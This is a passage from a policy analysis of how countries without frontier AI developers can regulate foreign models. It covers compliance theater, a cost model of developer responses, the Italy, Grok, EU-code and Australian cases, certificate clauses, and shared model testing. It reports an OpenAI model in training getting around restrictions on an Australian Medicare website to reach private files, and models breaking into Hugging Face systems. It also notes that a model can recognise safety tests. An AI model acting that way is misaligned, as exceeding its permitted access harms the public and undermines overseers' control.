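The pause on enforcement is a normal delay, and the duty to report to a ministry is a strength, but the low fine is a lasting weakness. A trial of whether a model helps people plan a biological attack might need 400 volunteers, as in the earlier example. Paying them $50 each would cost as much as the maximum fine, before the developer hired any experts. The ministry can also order corrections, which could matter much more to a developer than the fine, but it has no standard for deciding when one is necessary.

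Calling the act theater on this evidence would be unfair, because the government openly chose light rules and is not pretending to have strict ones. CEPA, a research group in Washington, describes the act as a light approach that comes with tax breaks and research funds for Korean AI companies and leaves most enforcement until after a system is on the market. The frontier duties would become theater if the pause ended, developers filed their risk assessments, and nobody at the ministry read them or asked a question. A year of enforcement should be enough to show whether that happens.

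CEPA is more doubtful about Peru, which has two AI laws similar to the EU's. Analysts warn that oversight is too weak to make them work. Without figures on staff, inspections or complaints, it is impossible to tell whether enforcement is merely delayed or the laws exist only on paper.

### Is theater harmless?

Some compliance theater is arguably worth tolerating. Walter suggests that a demanding international standard may help reformers inside a government even when firms don't yet meet it, because opponents must argue against an accepted norm. Strict enforcement can also do damage. If Japan had applied the American rule on one doubtful form of bank capital in 2003, it would probably have had to rescue, nationalize or close most of its important banks. And informed outsiders may not be fooled. Moody's, for example, largely ignored the official capital ratios and rated Indonesian and Thai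 banks as weak.

Depositors and voters don't have Moody's analysts, however, and governments can also act as if a rule on paper were being enforced. Walter found that several Asian governments removed restrictions on banks while adopting stricter safety rules that were supposed to make this safe, but they carried out the deregulation much more fully than the safety rules. Korea let its banks expand quickly into credit cards to rebuild their profits after the crisis, and the lending boom ended in a new wave of bad loans. The breast implant scandal did more direct harm, because patients and surgeons had relied on the certificate.

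Compliance theater also takes resources away from more useful work. Officials who spend a year writing rules for frontier models they can't test are not checking the AI tools in their own hospitals. The loss is greatest in countries with the fewest specialists, and it occurs even if nobody believes the rules are working.

False assurance seems most likely when people rely on a rule and have no other way to check the risk. Most buyers of frontier models in adopting states are in that position. A grid operator might give an AI agent more access to its control systems because the developer has filed a safety report with the ministry, without knowing that nobody there has read it. There is no direct evidence yet that AI laws have made anyone less careful in this way, but nobody seems to have looked for it. An adopting state could reduce the danger with little effort by publishing what its regulator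 has and has not checked, so that the operator would at least know it was relying on the developer's word.

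## Can one country without a frontier developer change what developers do?

A single country without a frontier developer can sometimes make a developer change its product, mainly for users in that country. No such country has clearly changed how a developer trains its models or tests them for frontier risk. Australia came closest in 2026, when OpenAI tightened its internal controls after one of its models broke into a government website. But Australia had no frontier AI law at the time, and OpenAI had other reasons to act.

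### The developer's four options

Suppose a country passes a safety rule that a foreign developer's model does not meet. The developer can change the model everywhere, at a cost G. It can comply only in that country, for example by filing a report or adding a filter for local users, at a cost L. It can leave the market and give up its profit there, V. Or it can ignore the rule, at an average cost of p × F, where p is the probability of getting caught and F is the penalty. A developer that cares only about money will take the cheapest option, so the model changes worldwide only if G is the smallest of the four costs.

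The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars.

| Situation | G | L | V | p × F | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak enforcement | 30 | 1 | 50 | 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 | Ignore the rule |
| Better detection | 30 | 1 | 50 | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | Comply locally |
| No local option, larger penalty | 30 | Impossible | 50 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | Change the model everywhere |
| The same, in a smaller market | 30 | Impossible | 20 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | Leave |

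In the first row, the regulator catches violations so rarely that the developer expects to lose only $400,000 by ignoring the rule. Once p rises above 5 percent, the $1 million local option becomes cheaper than ignoring it. Stricter enforcement has no further effect. Even if F were $1 billion, the developer would still spend $1 million on local paperwork and leave the model unchanged.

In the third row, the developer changes the model because it has no local way to comply, the expected penalty is higher than the cost of the change, and the market is worth more to it than the change costs. Small countries tend to fail the last condition. For example, 400,000 subscribers paying $20 a month bring in $96 million a year. If half is left after running costs, V is about $48 million. In the fourth row, V is only $20 million, so the developer leaves. The country loses the model, and everyone else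 keeps using it unchanged.

Korea's maximum fine of about $20,000 is lower than the cost of almost any form of compliance. A developer that feared only the fine would ignore the rule even if it were certain of getting caught. The power to block the service can be a much stronger deterrent. Suppose the country in the third row kept its $20 million fine but could also block the model after catching a violation. The developer would then risk losing $70 million, and half of that, $35 million, is more than the $30 million it would spend on changing the model. Blocking also doesn't require the country to collect money from a company with no local assets.

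This calculation leaves out other things that companies worry about. A developer may give in to a small country to avoid a public dispute, or refuse because it fears that larger countries will copy the rule. It may have wanted to make the change anyway, in which case G is close to zero and the law gets credit for a change it did not cause. If several countries ask for the same change, the developer pays G once but risks losing several markets by refusing, which is the basic argument for coalitions.

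### Can a developer comply in one market only?

One jurisdiction's rules can change products worldwide, as the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has done. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this influence of EU rules the Brussels effect. It is *de facto* when companies choose to sell EU-compliant products elsewhere, and *de jure* when other governments copy EU law. Few governments have copied the AI Act, so any influence it has on frontier models abroad is more likely to be *de facto*.

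The theory starts from the EU's large market. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* lists its other conditions: the EU must be able to design and impose its rules, the rules must be especially strict, demand must not fall much in response, and companies must be unable to sell different versions in different markets. An adopting state rarely has a large enough market or the capacity to design and impose such rules. It can still benefit if the EU has already made a developer pay G, because the change then costs the developer nothing extra, but it would get that benefit without borrowing the law. Borrowing the law mainly adds a legal ground for objecting if the developer later offers a weaker version locally.

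Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected parts of the AI Act, then still a proposal, to have a *de facto* effect. They emphasized the cost of making two versions of a product. If a rule affects a basic feature that is settled at the start of development, offering two versions means splitting the product early and maintaining two sets of technology ("early forking"), so it may be cheaper to sell the compliant version everywhere. They considered a *de facto* effect particularly likely for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, and less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. The proposal did not class foundation models as high-risk, but they thought developers might build some EU requirements into them anyway so that their customers' products would comply by default.

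According to Schwab and colleagues, Christoph contrasts AI with data protection to argue that a developer can sell one model everywhere and vary only the documents. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that collected and stored personal data, and then had no reason to keep weaker systems running elsewhere. With AI, the main expense is training, which the developer has already paid for, so L is low. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model itself. Even then, the EU would have to specify its requirements early enough to influence development.

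Iradukunda expects signatories to apply the EU code's safety measures worldwide, citing the cost of customizing a model for each market. The two positions differ less than they appear to, because both depend on what a particular rule requires.

| Requirement | Can a developer meet it in one country only? |
|---|---|
| Give documents to a regulator | Yes |
| Check users' ages or filter the model's answers | Yes, though users can hide their location |
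| Protect the model from theft | Hardly, since a thief can take a copy from wherever security is weakest |
| Remove dangerous material from the training data | Only by training a second model |
| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | The result holds everywhere, but the developer can act on it in one country only |

The requirement to test is the most important of these for frontier risk. If a developer tests whether its model can help people make biological weapons in order to comply with EU rules, the result applies to every copy of that model. If the result is bad, the developer could withhold the model from Europe and sell it elsewhere, and the EU could not force it to fix the model. But its lawyers and employees might not accept selling a product it knew to be dangerous, so it might well prefer to fix it.

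Crum (2025) finds in *Brussels effect or experimentalism* that the AI Act's influence abroad looks less like the Brussels effect than like experimentalist governance, in which regulators pursue broad goals in different ways and learn from each other's results. Korea, which uses a compute threshold but chose its own number, fits that description. If Crum is right, an adopting state should not expect one European rulebook to determine what developers do everywhere.

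### Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia

The main cases differ in whether the developer changed what users see or how it builds and tests models.

| Case | Changes for users | Changes to training or risk testing |
|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | Age check and privacy information | Users could keep their data out of later training |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok, 2026 | Limits on sexualized images of real people | None known |
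| The EU code, since 2025 | Few | Signatories promise risk tests, some of which they already ran |
| Australia and OpenAI, 2026 | None known | New internal measures on rogue agents |

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected, among other things, that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later, after adding an age check for Italian users, clearer privacy information, and a form that Europeans could use to object to their data being used in training. During the same weeks, it let users worldwide turn off their chat history, which kept their new conversations out of training, though it may have planned this anyway.

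In response to Italy's order, OpenAI briefly left the Italian market, limited most of its changes to Italy and Europe, and made one change for all users. It did not retrain the model. Italy had more leverage than its market alone would have given it, because the GDPR applied across the EU. Other European authorities were also asking questions and had set up a joint task force by mid-April. A country outside the EU that had copied the GDPR into its own law could have sent OpenAI an identical order, but without the same threat of action across the EU.

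In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualized images of real women and children on the social network X. Two smaller powers blocked Grok in response, Indonesia on January 10 and Malaysia the next day. Malaysia's regulator had already written to the companies and considered their reply inadequate because it relied mainly on users to report abuse. Within days, X announced that Grok would no longer let any user edit pictures of real people on X to put them in revealing clothing. It blocked some other images only in countries where they were illegal. Malaysia lifted its block later in January and Indonesia at the start of February, after X had promised further safeguards.

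A rule for all users is a worldwide change, which Italy did not achieve on most points. But Indonesia and Malaysia were not solely responsible for it. X had limited image generation to paying users the day before the Indonesian block, and regulators in Britain, the EU and California were also pursuing the companies that month. Some weeks later, reporters could still get Grok to produce sexualized images.

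Indonesia and Malaysia also had the advantage that anyone with an account could see what Grok was producing, so p was close to 1. A frontier regulator would lack this advantage, because nobody outside a developer can see whether it has properly tested a model for help with biological weapons.

The changes to Grok limited what it would produce, which is a reasonable remedy for abusive images. A filter that applies only to Indonesian users still protects Indonesians from much of the abuse by people around them. Such a filter would do almost nothing to prevent a pandemic, because the person who uses the model to help cause one could be anywhere. To reduce frontier risks, a country needs the change to apply abroad too, and developers have the least reason to agree to that.

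### Who signed the EU code

The EU has about 450 million people and can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, so a small country acting alone could hope for little more than the EU has achieved. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list.

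Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that the AI Act still binds companies that refuse to sign the code, and that they can choose another way to report how they comply. When Meta refused in July 2025, it argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act.

Developers that sign the code make a promise about risk testing, which Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia never obtained. But it is hard to tell how much that promise changed what developers do. Anthropic and OpenAI published their own frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities in 2023, and Google followed in 2024, so these companies had already incurred part of G before the code existed. A test that a developer added because of the code, or a release that it delayed, would be better evidence. But developers send their detailed reports to the AI Office, so outsiders mostly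 can't check for either.

Some companies have chosen to leave part of the European market. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU new Llama models that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation. The models were free to download, so Meta gave up little direct income. V is generally low for a free model, even in a market as large as Europe. A threat of exclusion is therefore weakest against freely downloadable models, which are also the hardest for a regulator to recall.

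A developer that leaves the EU market may still have some duties under the EU AI Act. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the act may cover models that are never publicly released. The Commission has at least begun to use its position. In November 2026 it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Answering questions is much easier for a developer than paying a fine or delaying a release, so this is weak evidence that the EU could enforce a demand that a developer wanted to resist.

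### Australia after the Medicare portal breach

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI model still in training got around the restrictions on an Australian website for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance system, and reached a section holding private files. OpenAI told the agency responsible 84 days later, on September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). It emailed a general inbox that staff checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is unclear whether the breach violated any Australian law.

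White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to members of parliament in October and described new internal measures for dealing with rogue agents. These measures affect how OpenAI runs its research, which makes this a better example of influence over development than the Italian or Grok cases. But OpenAI models had also broken into Hugging Face's systems that July, so the company might have tightened its controls even if Australia had never complained.

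On November 10, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would legislate to regulate frontier AI companies. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls from development to deployment, and notify the government of incidents quickly. They would also have to publish safety frameworks. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes a new regulator that would enforce the rules and work with Australia's AI Safety Institute. The institute could then report its findings to a body able to act on them, which most countries with such an institute lack. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, including one to consider criminal penalties for egregious violations.

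The standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, according to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026). Regulating companies is a good way to deal with models that developers keep in-house, because the law could cover models that aren't on the Australian market. A law about products on that market would probably have missed the model that entered the portal, which was a prototype.

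A developer could meet some of these duties for Australia alone. It might, for instance, block its agents in training from Australian government websites but not from the rest of the internet. A duty to report incidents is harder to limit to one country. The developer would notify only the Australian government, but it would first have to search its records of what its agents did, and that search would also turn up break-ins in other countries.

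Whether reporting a breach is worthwhile for a developer will depend on the penalties, which the government has not yet set. Suppose that reporting a breach costs a developer $1 million in investigations and bad publicity, and that Australia would otherwise find out 2 percent of the time. The penalty for hiding the breach would have to exceed $50 million for reporting to be cheaper. A heavy penalty for the breach itself could make the developer more reluctant to report it, so the penalty for hiding it needs to be much larger than the penalty for the breach.

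It is doubtful that Australia is borrowing its standards at all. Albanese calls the country a first mover, and Computer Weekly reports his claim that it would be the first to bring AI's effects on areas such as energy, copyright, employment and national security into a single national framework. White's account of the November plan mentions no foreign standard. The main duties resemble those in the EU code and California's SB 53, but governments facing the same problem could independently decide to require published frameworks and incident reports. The wording of the bill will be better evidence. Government documents so far define frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge, which is not California's definition or the EU's.

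Besides customers, Australia may be able to offer developers a site for training models. The Office of AI, created in July 2026, is responsible for writing the new standard and helping to "unlock AI training in Australia", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. OpenAI is helping to build a very large data center outside Sydney. Neely (2026) notes in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* that a September consultation paper proposed safety conditions for frontier training, including incident reporting. A developer that trained models in Australia would lose more by leaving, and inspectors could visit its equipment. However, a government that wants the investment may be reluctant to enforce the conditions, and developers can choose to train elsewhere.

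Australia's government intends to legislate in early 2027, so the country has not yet shown that a frontier law can change what developers do. So far, a developer has apologized and added some new controls within weeks in response to a public scandal there.

### The case against trying

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that safety advocates in countries without a frontier developer should stop trying to influence how models are built. He agrees with Iradukunda that developers can't practically build completely separate products for different markets, so a strict enough rule on market entry is in effect a rule on development. He also considers the safety chapter of the EU's code a very effective tool for carrying out the act. But he expects that if any requirement became a real burden, the developer would avoid it by getting the US government to intervene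 and use its economic weight. F in the earlier calculation would then be much smaller in practice than on paper.

Leicht also argues that regulating foreign companies through a consumer market works best the first time, while few politicians are paying attention. Officials built up compliance with the GDPR quietly, and it was well established by the time opposition grew. AI and foreign regulation of American technology companies are now both major political issues. He doubts that even a Democratic administration would welcome Europe's rules.

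He thinks the attempt can also do harm. American opponents of AI safety rules can dismiss them as European, and a government that pushes for frontier rules uses up its own influence in Washington for a benefit that the whole world shares. Advocates who ask their government to try lose credibility on matters where they could help their own country, such as defenses against AI-assisted attacks and preparation for lost jobs and tax revenue. He also isn't sure that the EU's transparency rules add much to SB 53.

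A developer may also doubt a country's threat to exclude it. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that most countries will need imported frontier AI because firms with weaker models could lose out to foreign competitors, and because criminals and hostile states will have models close to the frontier regardless. Italy managed without ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, when few organizations depended on it. The developer would know that a country whose hospitals and tax office ran on its model would find this much harder.

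Schwab and colleagues accept that these countries can't individually write treaties that bind frontier developers, but argue that they can still build the practical arrangements around such agreements and close gaps in their own laws without waiting for one. Developers also don't resist every European demand. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* notes that American companies already cooperate with EU enforcement on data portability and interoperability. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said publicly in the fall of 2026 that the EU would keep enforcing its rules despite American opposition, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, although critics within Europe complained that enforcement was slow and short of resources.

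Leicht expects public attention to strengthen resistance to foreign rules, but in Australia, attention to the Medicare breach gave the government a reason to write rules. Albanese was responding to an intrusion into Australia's own systems, so he didn't have to ask voters to sacrifice for the rest of the world. This kind of frontier regulation is much closer to the pursuit of national interest that Leicht recommends.

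His critique is strongest when a small country's demands are expensive to meet. If the country asked a developer to delay a release or retrain a model, the developer would have good reason to leave or appeal to the US government, and no case so far suggests that the country would win. The critique is weaker for demands that cost little, such as prompt incident reports, copies of what the developer already sends to the EU, or answers to a few dozen questions. A developer has little reason to start a diplomatic dispute to avoid a million dollars of paperwork. Meeting these demands wouldn't by itself make a model safer, but it would give the country information it could use to protect its own systems.

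### Memory chips and other chokepoints

Some countries without a frontier developer make things that frontier developers need. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, produce most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly enough. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only supplier of the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. If Korea threatened to stop memory exports, a developer could lose far more than its Korean customers. Leicht accepts that such leverage is real but calls using it "economically suicidal".

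This is hardly an exaggeration for Korea, which relies on the United States for its defense and whose semiconductors made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025. An export ban would also be a clumsy tool for AI safety. The memory goes to chipmakers such as Nvidia, so a ban would hit developers that follow Korean rules along with those that don't. Data centers that already have their chips would keep running, and the ban would do nothing about a dangerous model that a developer had already trained.

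A chokepoint can also weaken once a country uses it. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime labor, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to Korea. Korean companies found other suppliers and began making more of the chemicals at home, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. High-bandwidth memory is harder to replace than those chemicals, but the American company Micron also makes it and would have a strong reason to expand production if Korea restricted exports.

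Bargaining over supply is more realistic than cutting it off. Leicht himself urges countries to use their bottlenecks aggressively in negotiations, though he wants them to secure reliable access to AI, not control over how developers build it. In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix to supply memory for its Stargate data centers. Alongside deals like these, Korea's government could ask for something modest, such as early access to new models for its safety institute, which has no legal power to demand it. A few weeks of testing would burden the developer much less than a delay in its memory supply, and Korea could make that clear without threatening anyone.

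## How can countries with little capacity make borrowed standards work?

The easiest improvement for a country with a small regulator is to add a few lines to its statute that let it question and withdraw its acceptance of a foreign certificate, instead of accepting it automatically. Countries can also share the work of reviewing and testing, as medicines regulators in southern Africa do, and make joint demands of developers. So far, joint demands on frontier developers have produced only promises that no country can enforce.

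### Rewriting the clause

A bare clause of the "certified abroad, accepted here" kind might read: "The Authority shall accept a model that holds a certificate from a recognized foreign body." The regulator gets a certificate and has no power to refuse it. An invented replacement could read:

1. The Authority may accept a foreign certificate for a model once the developer has supplied the full evaluation report, including the methods, the version and safeguards tested, and any results left out of the public version.
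2. The developer shall notify the Authority within 72 hours of a serious incident, or of a foreign authority's investigation, order or restriction concerning the model.
3. The Authority shall review every 12 months whether the foreign standard still gives the protection it gave when this Act took effect, and shall publish its conclusion.
4. The Authority may suspend its acceptance for renewable periods of 90 days if it reasonably suspects a risk of serious harm, whether or not the foreign body has acted.

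The costs below are also invented, and assume that five developers each submit three models a year.

| Addition | Failure it guards against | Working days per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full evidence | A certificate that covers less than people think, as with PIP's breast implants | 120, or eight per model |
| Notice | Hearing of trouble late, as Australia did 84 days after the Medicare breach | 30 |
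| Yearly review | A standard that has become weaker or out of date | 20 |
| Power to suspend | Having to wait for the foreign regulator to act first | 30, for one case |

The total is 200 days, or about one full-time job. In practice, the team would need two or three staff, because few people understand both evaluation methods and administrative law, and an incident can happen during a holiday.

The first condition puts the duty on the developer because confidentiality rules may prevent the foreign regulator from sharing its file. Some passages could help an attacker, so the adopting country's regulator could agree to read those on the developer's premises. A long report can still prove very little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses this problem now that leading companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations. The eight days per model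 are for working out what the evaluators tested, how hard they tried and what they could not see.

Notice of foreign enforcement matters because a foreign government's decision can change a product overnight. In June 2026, after a US export control decision, Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all users. State secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed in a written answer to the Dutch parliament that European users had abruptly lost access because of a domestic American decision, with no European say and no way to appeal. A notice clause could not have reversed this, and notice within 72 hours would have come too late to warn anyone. But a regulator would at least have learned why the models were gone, which affects whether a hospital should plan to use them again. The clause also needs an exception for cases where foreign law forbids a developer to reveal an investigation.

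The ministry might miss the yearly review. Letting the reference lapse when that happens could leave the country with no rule at all, but letting it continue without consequence would give the ministry little reason to do the review. A sensible compromise would keep the reference in force but require the minister to explain the delay to parliament.

The power to suspend a model is easy to write into law but could be the most disruptive to use. A tax office that relies on a model can't replace it quickly, for example. The regulator could begin by stopping new sales and removing the model from sensitive systems, and cut off existing users only if the danger justified it. A country also has to check that its trade agreements allow these measures.

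The biggest weakness of the rewritten clause is that a developer may not care whether the country accepts its certificate. If it can sell the model online anyway, it has no reason to hand over a report. The statute therefore has to make acceptance a condition for something the developer wants, such as the right to sell to ministries, hospitals and grid operators. A small country controls those purchases even if it can't block a website.

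### How medicines regulators rely on each other

The World Health Organization (WHO) has estimated that about 70 percent of national medicines regulators can't fully perform their core functions. Its 2021 guidance recommends that regulators, including well-funded ones, routinely use other agencies' work. The WHO distinguishes reliance, in which the local regulator still makes the decision, from recognition, in which it accepts the other agency's decision. "Certified abroad, accepted here" is recognition, and the rewritten clause changes it to reliance.

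The WHO also has a procedure that works much like the full-evidence condition. It assesses certain medicines, such as treatments for HIV and malaria. If the manufacturer agrees, the WHO gives national regulators its confidential assessment and inspection reports. The regulators aim to decide within 90 days and can still refuse. They must check that the product is the same one the WHO assessed, including that it comes from the same factory.

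In 2013 Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began reviewing some medicines jointly, in a scheme called ZaZiBoNa. Other countries in the region joined later. A manufacturer applies in every participating country where it wants to sell. Assessors from one country write the first report, those from a second check it, and the whole group meets to discuss it. The group sends the manufacturer a single list of questions and then recommends approval or refusal, but each national regulator makes its own decision.

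In its first six years or so, ZaZiBoNa assessed about 300 products and took a median of roughly nine months to reach a recommendation. National reviews in the region had often taken two years or more. This comparison somewhat overstates the time saved, because a recommendation isn't an approval and some countries took many more months to register the product. Some of the scheme's evaluators had also helped to run it, though they did identify practical problems, including manufacturers that did not send exactly the same file to every country.

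There is less evidence about quality. A second country checks each report, and assessors from smaller agencies learn by working with more experienced colleagues, so the reviews are probably better than many of these agencies could manage alone. But nobody has shown that the reviews have made medicines safer for patients in these countries. The WHO estimated in 2017 that about one in ten medical products in low- and middle-income countries was substandard or falsified, and a good review of the manufacturer's file doesn't stop fakes from entering the supply chain later.

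The African Medicines Agency is meant to extend this kind of cooperation to the whole continent. It will coordinate joint reviews and inspections, while national regulators keep the final decision. Its treaty took effect in November 2021, but the agency got its first director general only in 2025, so it has few results of its own yet.

An AI version of ZaZiBoNa could divide developers' safety reports among its members in the same way. With 15 reports a year and five countries, each country would write three first reviews and check three others. The members would not need a laboratory, because they would review the developers' evidence, as ZaZiBoNa's assessors mostly do with manufacturers' evidence. But medicines regulators have two advantages. Most of ZaZiBoNa's applications are for generic medicines, and scientists agree on how to show that a generic matches the original. A manufacturer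 also has to apply before it can legally sell a medicine, so the regulator gets the file without having to ask for it.

### Security products: some countries certify, others accept

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. About 30 countries belong to an arrangement for recognizing each other's certificates. Members can choose to run certification schemes and issue certificates, as the United States, Germany and Japan do, or only to accept other members' certificates, as Ethiopia and Finland do. Both kinds of member sit on the management committee, so a country doesn't need a laboratory to have a say in how the arrangement works.

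A country that wants to issue certificates must first let other members watch its evaluators work on real products, and members later re-examine each other's schemes. Singapore joined as a member that only accepted certificates and began issuing its own in 2019. The United Kingdom stopped issuing them that same year. An adopting state could likewise start by accepting other countries' AI evaluations and decide later whether to build the capacity to do its own.

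The members have become more cautious about which certificates they promise to accept. They used to recognize those up to the fourth of seven assurance levels. In 2014 they limited this to the second level, except for products evaluated against detailed requirements they had worked out together. Without such requirements, evaluators in different countries could not easily produce comparable results. AI evaluators agree even less on methods, so a similar arrangement for frontier models could sensibly begin with a few narrow tests.

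The arrangement can't prevent a shared mistake. In 2017, Czech researchers found that chips made by the German company Infineon generated encryption keys that an attacker could work out. The chips had passed Common Criteria evaluations at levels well above those that members must accept. About 750,000 Estonian identity cards contained them. The researchers told Infineon in February, but the Estonian authorities learned of the problem only at the end of August. Estonia prepared a software update and suspended the affected cards' certificates in early November. It had the power to suspend them, but it could have had six more months to prepare if the manufacturer had been required to notify foreign users.

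### Why shared testing should not mean a single tester

Suppose a tester has a 60 percent chance of finding a given dangerous flaw. If ten countries rely on that tester, there is a 40 percent chance that all ten miss the flaw, and adding an eleventh country doesn't change that. If the countries instead use three such testers whose results are independent, the chance that all three miss the flaw is about 6 percent (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064).

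Real testers are less independent than this because they tend to share blind spots. They use many of the same published test questions, get similar access from the developer, and have similar training. Some use AI models to grade the answers, and those models can make the same mistakes. A model that recognizes one test may recognize the others. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the science of outside evaluation and the evaluators' independence from developers.

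The effect can be large. Suppose the three testers' methods all miss the same quarter of dangerous flaws, and each tester finds any other flaw with probability 0.8. Each still finds 0.75 × 0.8 = 60 percent of all flaws, as before. But the chance that all three miss a flaw is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2³ = 0.256, four times as high as with independent testers.

A fourth tester using the same methods would reduce this only to about 0.251. A tester using quite different methods, which found half of the flaws in the blind spot but none of the others, would reduce it to 0.131. So a country with native speakers of a language that the large institutes don't test could add more to a group than another well-equipped laboratory could.

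More testers also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly objects to 5 percent of safe models, at least one of three independent testers will object to about 14 percent of them. Requiring two testers to agree would cut false alarms to under 1 percent, but the group would find a real flaw only 65 percent of the time, which is hardly better than one tester. A reasonable rule would be to question the developer after one objection and to suspend the model after two, or after one that the developer can't answer.

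Countries could leave tests for some hazards, such as help with biological weapons, to two or three secure institutes. Every additional tester would have to store dangerous results securely, and developers will not give early access to 30 governments. Countries could divide up the remaining tests, such as whether safeguards work in local languages or whether a model can help attack equipment that their own power grids use.

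### Certifying countries instead of companies

A stronger form of cooperation would pressure the governments that host developers. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, for how well they oversee AI. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialized chips to those countries.

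A country might have to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate. A member that stopped enforcing them would then lose access to the other members' markets, which would counter the usual temptation in a coalition to leave enforcement to others. Members would have to agree to ignore the rules together, which is much harder than each quietly ignoring them alone. Trager and colleagues also suggest that the organization could monitor companies for governments that want this, so that poorer countries could join at low cost. National regulators would still apply the standards, which should make countries with frontier developers less worried about losing industrial secrets.

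The US Federal Aviation Administration has rated foreign aviation authorities in this way since 1992. It assesses whether a country's regulator meets international standards, without rating each airline. If the regulator fails, that country's airlines can't add flights to the United States, and American airlines can't sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers. Mexico lost its top rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023, after changing its aviation law and improving its oversight.

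Aviation ratings work because Mexico's airlines need the American market. With frontier AI, most countries need American products, and the United States is the country they would have to certify. If it stayed out of the scheme, members would have to ban goods containing American AI, which could now include a large share of software. A ban would probably hurt the members more than the developers. Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group could start the scheme and expand it, but a group without the United States or China would be certifying countries that do little frontier development.

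A group could still use a milder version for things its members control. For example, members could agree that their ministries will buy frontier models only from developers whose home regulator can demand evidence and restrict a model. This would not cut anyone off from the technology, and a developer willing to lose one country's purchases might be less willing to lose those of twenty. The certifying body would need to judge the regulator's actual record, because audits of aviation and money laundering rules have found large gaps between laws and practice.

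### The International Network and its joint tests

The closest thing to a shared testing body is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments set it up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members met in Seoul in July 2026, as the network completed its first best-practice guidance.

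Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have developed their methods partly through joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot in 2024, according to the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, and Kenya took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). This second test examined how well models follow safety rules in ten languages, including Kiswahili. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, which a country relying only on English-language results would have missed.

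The third test, in 2025, examined AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists the test's subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The same three countries led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Only three members ran the cybersecurity evaluations. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) names the EU's AI Office as one of them. The network therefore relied on a small part of its membership for one of the subjects closest to frontier risk.

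Joint tests can also reveal problems with the tests themselves. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* reports that automated and human graders sometimes disagreed because people had different views of a task and its context. For example, an agent that forwards a colleague's phone number might be helpful in one workplace but breach privacy in another. A country that relies only on a borrowed automated score is also accepting someone else's judgment about which behavior is acceptable.

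If all ten members of the network use the same testing procedure, a small country can easily compare their findings, but the members are more likely to miss the same flaw. They could keep results comparable and reduce this risk by running a common set of tests and requiring each institute to add one of its own.

Developers don't have to submit models to the network, and members don't have to act on what a joint test finds. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, isn't on the published lists of participants in the second and third tests. The exercises are useful training and have produced methods that others can copy, but they don't give Kenya or any other member power over a developer.

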